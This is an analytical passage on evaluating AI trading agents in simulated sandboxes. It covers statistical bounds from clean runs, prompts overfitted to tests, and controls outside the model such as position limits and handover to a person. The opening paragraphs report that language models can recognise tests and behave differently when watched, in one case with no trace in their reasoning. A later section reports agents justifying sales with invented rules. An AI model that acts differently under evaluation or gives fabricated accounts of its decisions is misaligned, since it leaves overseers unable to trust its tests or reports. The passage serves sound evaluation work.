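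In *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025), simple classifiers that read the internal activity of Llama-3.3-70B could separate test prompts from real ones. This shows that the model represents the difference, but not that it acts on it. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) describes a case in which Claude 3.7 did act on this difference, correctly recognising a test and then deciding against misbehaving. A model's written reasoning may not reveal such behaviour, since the forum post *where we are on evaluation awareness* says that Anthropic's Mythos showed it with no trace in its reasoning.

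None of these works measures a trading agent, and it is not obvious how one would behave if it suspected a test. It might follow its mandate unusually carefully, or take more risk because no money is at stake.

A model cannot treat identical inputs differently, except by chance. If the sandbox sends prompts in exactly the live format, with ordinary account balances and real company names, the model has few clues that it is being tested. But masking, which keeps the model from recognising crises it has memorised, removes this realism because coded names and rescaled prices look artificial. The crash may also be a clue, because a market that falls by a fifth in an hour is far more common in tests than in live trading.

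A firm can measure the effect in its own agent by showing it the same market states twice, once with a note that the account uses simulated money and once with a note that the money is real. If the agent sells in about half the cases, reliably detecting a difference of ten percentage points in how often it sells takes about 390 answers to each version. A difference would show that the note affects the agent's decisions, but finding none would be weaker evidence that the agent treats simulated and real money alike, because it may disregard the note and judge from other signs whether the money is real.

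### Prompts tuned to the test

Developers who see a test's results usually change the model until it passes. *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper by DX Terminal Pro's developers, describes this process. The developers revised the prompt 24 times in about three weeks, using test runs and 3,000 replayed scenarios. The tests revealed that agents were justifying sales with rules that didn't exist, such as "Hierarchy rule #2", and the revisions cut this from 57 to 3 per cent of sales.

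The later paper reports that after the launch, with the prompt and model frozen, 13.3 per cent of trades involved fabrication, falling to 6.1 per cent over three weeks. The two papers may define fabrication differently, and the earlier one counts sales while the later one counts all trades. Still, if the prompt had partly fitted the scenarios used to revise it, one would expect a higher rate outside the test.

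Hidden scenarios are the standard defence against overfitting, but each works only once, and real crises can't be produced on demand. Simulators can easily generate new scenarios, but if they all come from one simulator, a model can be fitted to its quirks even if no scenario is reused.

### What fifty clean runs prove

Suppose a model gets through 50 independent simulated crises without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)⁵⁰. Setting that equal to 5 per cent gives

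p = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 5.8%

At 95 per cent confidence, the model could still fail in about 6 per cent of such crises. After n clean runs, the upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 3/n, so ruling out a rate above 1 per cent takes about 300 clean runs, and ruling out a rate above 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000.

The bound applies only to crises drawn the way the simulator draws them. If the 50 runs were divided equally among five kinds of crisis, each kind had only ten runs, and the bound for each is 26 per cent. Runs that share a market path also provide less evidence than the same number of independent runs. Barton and colleagues found that treating trades on the same day as independent made their intervals about 2.5 times too narrow, which is equivalent to overstating the sample size sixfold. Fifty runs with that much overlap would provide about as much evidence as eight independent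 runs, and the bound would be 31 per cent.

More seeds narrow the bound without making the simulator more realistic. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that the next crisis will be of a kind the simulator cannot produce, and nothing is known about the model's behaviour there. In the worst case it always fails in such a crisis. The overall bound after 50 clean runs is then

0.8 × 5.8% + 20% ≈ 25%

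The figure is still slightly above 20 per cent after 5,000 clean runs. The 20 per cent is a guess, and no amount of simulation can estimate it. After a few hundred runs, a firm will usually learn more by building a second simulator with different assumptions than by running the first one again.

### Results that do not need a perfect simulator

A failure in a sandbox is easier to interpret than a pass. If a model sells twice what the client ordered whenever a confirmation arrives late, one repeatable run proves that the fault exists. The tester still has to check that the trigger could occur in a real market. This is easy for a fault in handling messages, but a crash that depends on how simulated market makers behave has to be confirmed in another simulator.

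A sandbox can also rank two versions of a model under stated conditions. When both face the same 50 scenarios, any simulator error that affects them equally cancels out. If the new version does better in 35 of them, chance is an unlikely explanation (p = 0.007). The four systems that Yu and colleagues took from backtest to real money kept the same order even though their returns changed, which is consistent with this view. But a simulator can favour one version's strategy. For example, a simulated market where prices never recover favours a model that rushes its trades. The ranking is therefore established only for the conditions tested.

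The evidence is strongest for controls outside the model. A position limit should block an order whenever the position is too large, however other traders behave, so proving that it works requires a realistic copy of the firm's systems, not realistic simulated traders. Testers should include the routine parts of those systems. In Barton and colleagues' second fleet, protective orders that close a position after a set loss or gain improved results by 0.39 percentage points per position in a replay. Then a software limit on the number of these orders left 24 of 35 new positions unprotected during one 48-hour period.

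### Why small releases rarely meet a crisis

Shadow running and small releases show how a model handles live data and real trades, but they reveal little about extreme stress, mostly because it is rare. If a severe episode occurs on average once every two years, a four-week pilot has about a 4 per cent chance of including one, and a year of shadow running has a 39 per cent chance.

A gradual release can also miss a fault that occurs in calm markets if the condition that triggers it is absent during the rollout. Knight installed its new code in stages over several days from 27 July, but the retail programme opened only on 1 August. The orders that carried the reused flag apparently began that morning, so the earlier stages did not reveal the fault.

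A firm can learn more from these methods by continuing to use them after release. It can run the approved version in shadow alongside the current one for as long as the product exists, and save every input on volatile days. It can then check whether the two versions diverged under real stress, and replay those days to test the next model. The firm can also restrict the model to conditions like those it has passed in tests, and hand control to a simpler rule or a person if volatility or the spread goes beyond that range. Because this handover is a control outside the model, a sandbox can test it thoroughly, including whether anyone is at the desk to take over.
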